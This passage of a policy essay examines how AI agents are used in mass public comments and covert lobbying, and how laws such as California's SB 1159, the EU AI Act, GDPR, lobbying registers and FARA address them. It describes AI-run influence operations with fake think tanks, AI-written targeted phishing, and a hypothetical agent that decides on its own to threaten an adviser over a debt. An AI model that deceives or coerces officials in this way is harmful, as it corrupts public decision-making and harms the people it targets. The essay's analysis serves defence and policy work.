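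A token would prove that a constituent approved a message, not who wrote it. That seems like the right test, since someone who uses a chatbot to write a clear letter is still a constituent. But people can sell their approval or give it carelessly. A campaign could offer gift cards for it, as the broadband industry's marketing firms did in 2017.

### Anonymity and the right to petition

Identity checks can silence people with good reasons to hide their names. A worker at a metal importer might support the mining bill but write in only if their employer can't find out. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because of this kind of fear. California's open-meeting law lets people comment under an alias. The campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee that officials who tried to separate human comments from AI ones would probably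 have to invade the commenters' privacy.

California's governor signed SB 1159, a law on AI participation in government, on 30 September 2026. It states that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making. People may still use AI in their own dealings with government if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency.

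The bill's author, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). Nobody voted against the bill in either chamber, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

The ban on invented participants is the most useful part. The Assembly committee noted that no government agency treated AI as a person anyway, so the effect of the new definition is unclear. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide in California. The committee says these tools check images, audio and video. They could expose a fake witness on a video call, but most of the suspect comments in California were emails.

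The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, fears that an agency could avoid an awkward records request by declaring the requester an AI. The volume limit adds to this danger, because a journalist who sends the same request to 400 cities may not look like an ordinary participant. An agency should at least have to give the requester a chance to respond before it ignores a request.

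The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make federal agencies check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also label mass comments, and could publish one sample with a count instead of every copy. Each agency would need a policy on how it considers computer-generated comments, and government auditors would report on how common such comments are.

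The human check would probably have stopped the student who filed millions of automated comments in 2017. It would do less against a marketing firm whose employees submit invented responses by hand, because a human is submitting them. The bill defines mass comments as "identical, or substantively identical", which might include one argument in ten thousand different wordings, but agencies would have to decide how similar comments must be to meet that definition.

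Agencies can also use AI to group comments. Public Citizen says some already use AI in rulemaking, and cites official advice that agencies consider being open about their use of it. Openness seems particularly important when AI groups comments, because a citizen whose original argument is filed as a duplicate may never find out.

The right to petition lets people send officials their views, but it doesn't require officials to agree or even to listen, as the US Supreme Court said in a 1984 case about college teachers. An office can therefore give unverified mail less weight without refusing it. This seems a better default than requiring senders to identify themselves, as long as someone still reads the anonymous letters for facts that staff can check.

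### Who is behind the witness?

Deceiving a committee through a witness or a think tank takes few messages, so staff have time to check each one. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose payments from foreign governments related to the subject of the hearing. The rule helps when witnesses are honest or afraid of being caught lying, but a committee still has to check the disclosures.

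A clerk could do some checks quickly, such as phoning an organisation on an independently found number, asking to speak to two of its members, and searching online for a few sentences from its reports. In the UAE-linked operation, a call to the real Sudanese human rights group might have exposed the use of its identity. A text search would probably have raised doubts about the International Burke Institute, since most of the articles OpenAI checked were copies. An email to the University of Bergen could have tested Manuel Godsin's supposed doctorate.

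These checks work less well on a front organisation with real employees, such as the research centre in Latin America whose staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Those staff could have answered every question honestly without naming the sponsor. A committee would need to ask who funds the organisation and trace its money, which takes longer and may require legal powers.

Small groups could suffer if committees demand audited accounts from everyone. A new residents' group may have no website, office or record of past work, just like a fake one. Asking to meet two members is fairer than asking for paperwork, because a real group can easily arrange a meeting.

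### Protecting and warning staff

Public bodies can make profiling harder by publishing less about officials' private lives. A 2022 US law lets federal judges demand that data brokers and many websites remove details such as their home addresses. Congress passed it after a lawyer who had compiled a dossier on a judge killed the judge's son. Legislatures could offer similar help to members and their aides, whose employers often leave them to manage their own data.

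Removing personal information wouldn't stop an agent from reading officials' votes and speeches, which should stay public because voters need them. It also can't recall copies already made or prevent an agent from inferring details that were never published. The volunteer whose restaurant posts revealed a weekly commute, for example, had published no address. Staff directories are a harder case because removing them would hide aides from small charities that have no contacts, as well as from strangers with bad intentions. An office could publish each aide's policy area and a shared email address but leave out personal accounts and career histories.

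Warnings help staff recognise an approach. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, alerted members of parliament and their staff to two LinkedIn recruiters whom it linked to Chinese intelligence. Such alerts work best when they describe a recognisable pattern, such as an offer of easy money for an "analyst" and a quick move to private messages, because an operator can change names within a day.

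Software could make the warnings more personal. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) proposes agents that profile their own user's exposure to spot targeted phishing ("whaling" is phishing aimed at powerful people). In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, 54% of recipients clicked on emails that an AI had written from profiles, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic scams.

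The system works in four stages:

1. One agent collects public information about the user's duties, contacts, habits and work calendar, and lists weaknesses.
2. Another describes situations in which an attacker could exploit them, such as a fake notice just before a grant report is due.
3. A third adds internal information, such as who normally approves payments, and writes a defence profile.
4. A fourth compares each incoming email with that profile, gives it a risk score and explains what to check. The user makes the final decision.

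Miyamoto and colleagues designed their tool for Japanese university staff and tried it on two members of their own research group, using sample emails. It flagged messages that impersonated grant administrators or the IT department. The trial was too small to measure how many attacks the tool would miss or how many legitimate emails it would flag.

The system may also be poorly suited to detecting covert lobbying. It rated one email, with a newspaper opinion piece attached, as low to moderate risk, partly because it didn't ask for passwords or money. A sham association that asks only for a meeting might get the same rating. A version for legislative staff would need to check the sender's claims about itself as well as its request.

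The defence profile is also a security risk because it combines a person's weaknesses with private details of how the office works. Anyone who stole it would have a better file than an agent could build from public sources. A legislature that tried using such profiles should keep them on its own systems and let staff refuse to take part.

### What EU AI law covers

Two hypothetical campaigns against the mining bill show what current law covers. In the first, a genuine association of metal importers names its members and uses AI agents to profile the committee and write to it under the association's name. In the second, the consultancy campaigns covertly for the foreign government that owns the mines.

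The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers of the most powerful models, not to campaigners. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which is broad enough to cover legislators and ministers.

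Signatories have to assess this risk before release, using versions of the model with the fewest safeguards where necessary. They generally have to let independent experts test the model too. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter could make those companies' models safer for both campaigns to use, but it provides no way to distinguish the importers from the consultancy.

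Developers still have to decide what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed manipulation through chatbots, applications and widely distributed content, but none of these examples is specific to officials. An experiment with former legislative staff would fit the code's definition better than another test on simulated voters.

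The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
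4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The importers' campaign doesn't meet the second condition. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains what the AI system is for and how it works. The association would therefore be safest if it told officials that it was using agents.

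The consultancy's campaign probably meets the first three conditions, since it uses false evidence and a false identity to change the chair's decision. The fourth is harder to meet because the guidelines concentrate on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and the chair suffers none of these by postponing a vote. People near the poisoned rivers might be harmed in these ways, and harm to others counts, but a regulator would have to show a plausible link between the AI's deception and their illness.

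The guidelines also call for reading the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The ban therefore probably does not cover most covert lobbying.

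The ban is more likely to apply if an agent threatens an adviser over a debt, because the adviser could suffer serious distress or financial loss. It doesn't require a human to have intended the manipulation, so it could apply even if the agent decided on its own to make the threat. A developer would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and the behaviour was incidental.

The AI Act separately treats systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, but those rules won't apply until December 2027, and they don't cover attempts to influence how legislators vote on bills.

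Data protection law may be more useful, because it applies to the profile itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations that collect someone's personal data from sources other than that person usually have to tell them within a month. Both campaigns could breach this rule, and the consultancy would find it very hard to justify using stolen emails. But a regulator can't act until it learns that a profile exists, and the rule could also apply to the charity's two-page briefing.

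### Registers and foreign agents

Lobbying registers are designed to show who is paying for lobbying. The EU's Transparency Register requires consultancies to name their clients, and organisations must register before they can meet European commissioners. The importers would register and continue their campaign. The consultancy might name a false client when it registers, or use email and avoid meetings that require registration. The main penalty is removal from the register, which matters little to an organisation created for one campaign.

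In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people who are paid to lobby the federal government. It generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Time spent on research and preparation for those contacts counts as lobbying.

AI could bring some lobbyists below this threshold. Suppose the importers' policy officer works 400 hours a quarter and lobbies for 100, or 25%. If an agent takes over the research and drafting, the officer might need only 30 hours, or 7.5%. On a plain reading, the officer would no longer count as a lobbyist, and if the association had no other lobbyists, it could leave the register while sending more letters than before. An organisation with its own lobbyists is also exempt from registering if it spends $16,000 or less on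 lobbying in a quarter, and that sum buys far more work from agents than from people.

Legislators could close this gap by counting the work of an organisation's software, or the number of officials it contacts. California considered linking AI to its lobbying rules. An early version of SB 1159 covered the Political Reform Act of 1974, which regulates lobbying in the state, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1159* (2026). The final law doesn't cover that act.

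The US Foreign Agents Registration Act best fits the case of the covert sponsor. It requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register, report their activities and label the material they distribute. The consultancy would break the law by hiding its client, even if its study was accurate. The importers would rarely need to register under the Act. If some of their members were foreign companies, they could usually use the ordinary lobbying register instead.

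The act's main weakness is enforcement. US prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2015, and in February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The consultancy's use of stolen emails might qualify, but creating a false think tank might not by itself. A sponsor that once needed people in Washington could now use agents to run much of the campaign from abroad. It is less clear how the act applies to someone who never enters the country, and US prosecutors would struggle to arrest that person.

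| Rule | Importers' association | Covert foreign sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to the developer, not the association | Applies to the developer, not the sponsor |
| EU ban on manipulation | Allows the campaign | Probably misses it unless someone suffers significant harm |
| EU data protection law | May require it to tell officials about their profiles | Makes the stolen emails very hard to justify |
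| EU Transparency Register | Needed for some meetings | Requires the consultancy to name its client, with weak penalties |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Applies above the time and spending limits | Doesn't replace foreign-agent registration |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Rarely applies | Requires registration, but enforcement is rare |
| California's SB 1159 | Lets it take part, but doesn't count its agents as people | Forbids using AI to invent people who write to state or local agencies |

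### Keeping lobbying open to small groups

Registration and reporting rules take up a larger share of a small group's time. Suppose compliance takes 60 hours a year. That is 0.3% of working time for a firm whose ten lobbyists work 20,000 hours between them, but 6% for a charity whose one part-time policy officer works 1,000 hours. The charity may decide to stop writing to officials, even though it didn't cause the problem the rules are meant to address.

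Strict rules could also remove one of the main benefits of agents, which is helping people lobby who otherwise couldn't. According to a Guardian account quoted in the California committee's analysis, a couple in Kent, England, created a service called Objector after estimating that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a planning application near their home. The service looks for grounds for objection, then writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. Experts warned that it could bring the planning system to a halt, but wealthy objectors could always hire a consultant to do the same work.

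A council could handle the extra letters by setting a length limit, grouping similar arguments and answering each one once. This would reduce its work without requiring it to check whether a person or a machine wrote each letter. Residents would also remain free to use AI, which matters most to those who write poorly, speak another language or have a disability.

Sponsorship rules can also be light. Legislatures could require every paid campaign to state in one line who is paying for the message, and require detailed reports only from organisations that spend heavily or contact many officials. In 1954 the US Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for paid lobbyists who contact Congress directly, so such a rule has a stronger legal basis than one making every citizen prove their identity. The charity could comply in ten seconds. If the consultancy lied, a prosecutor would need to prove only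 who paid for the letter, which is much easier than proving that an AI had manipulated the chair.
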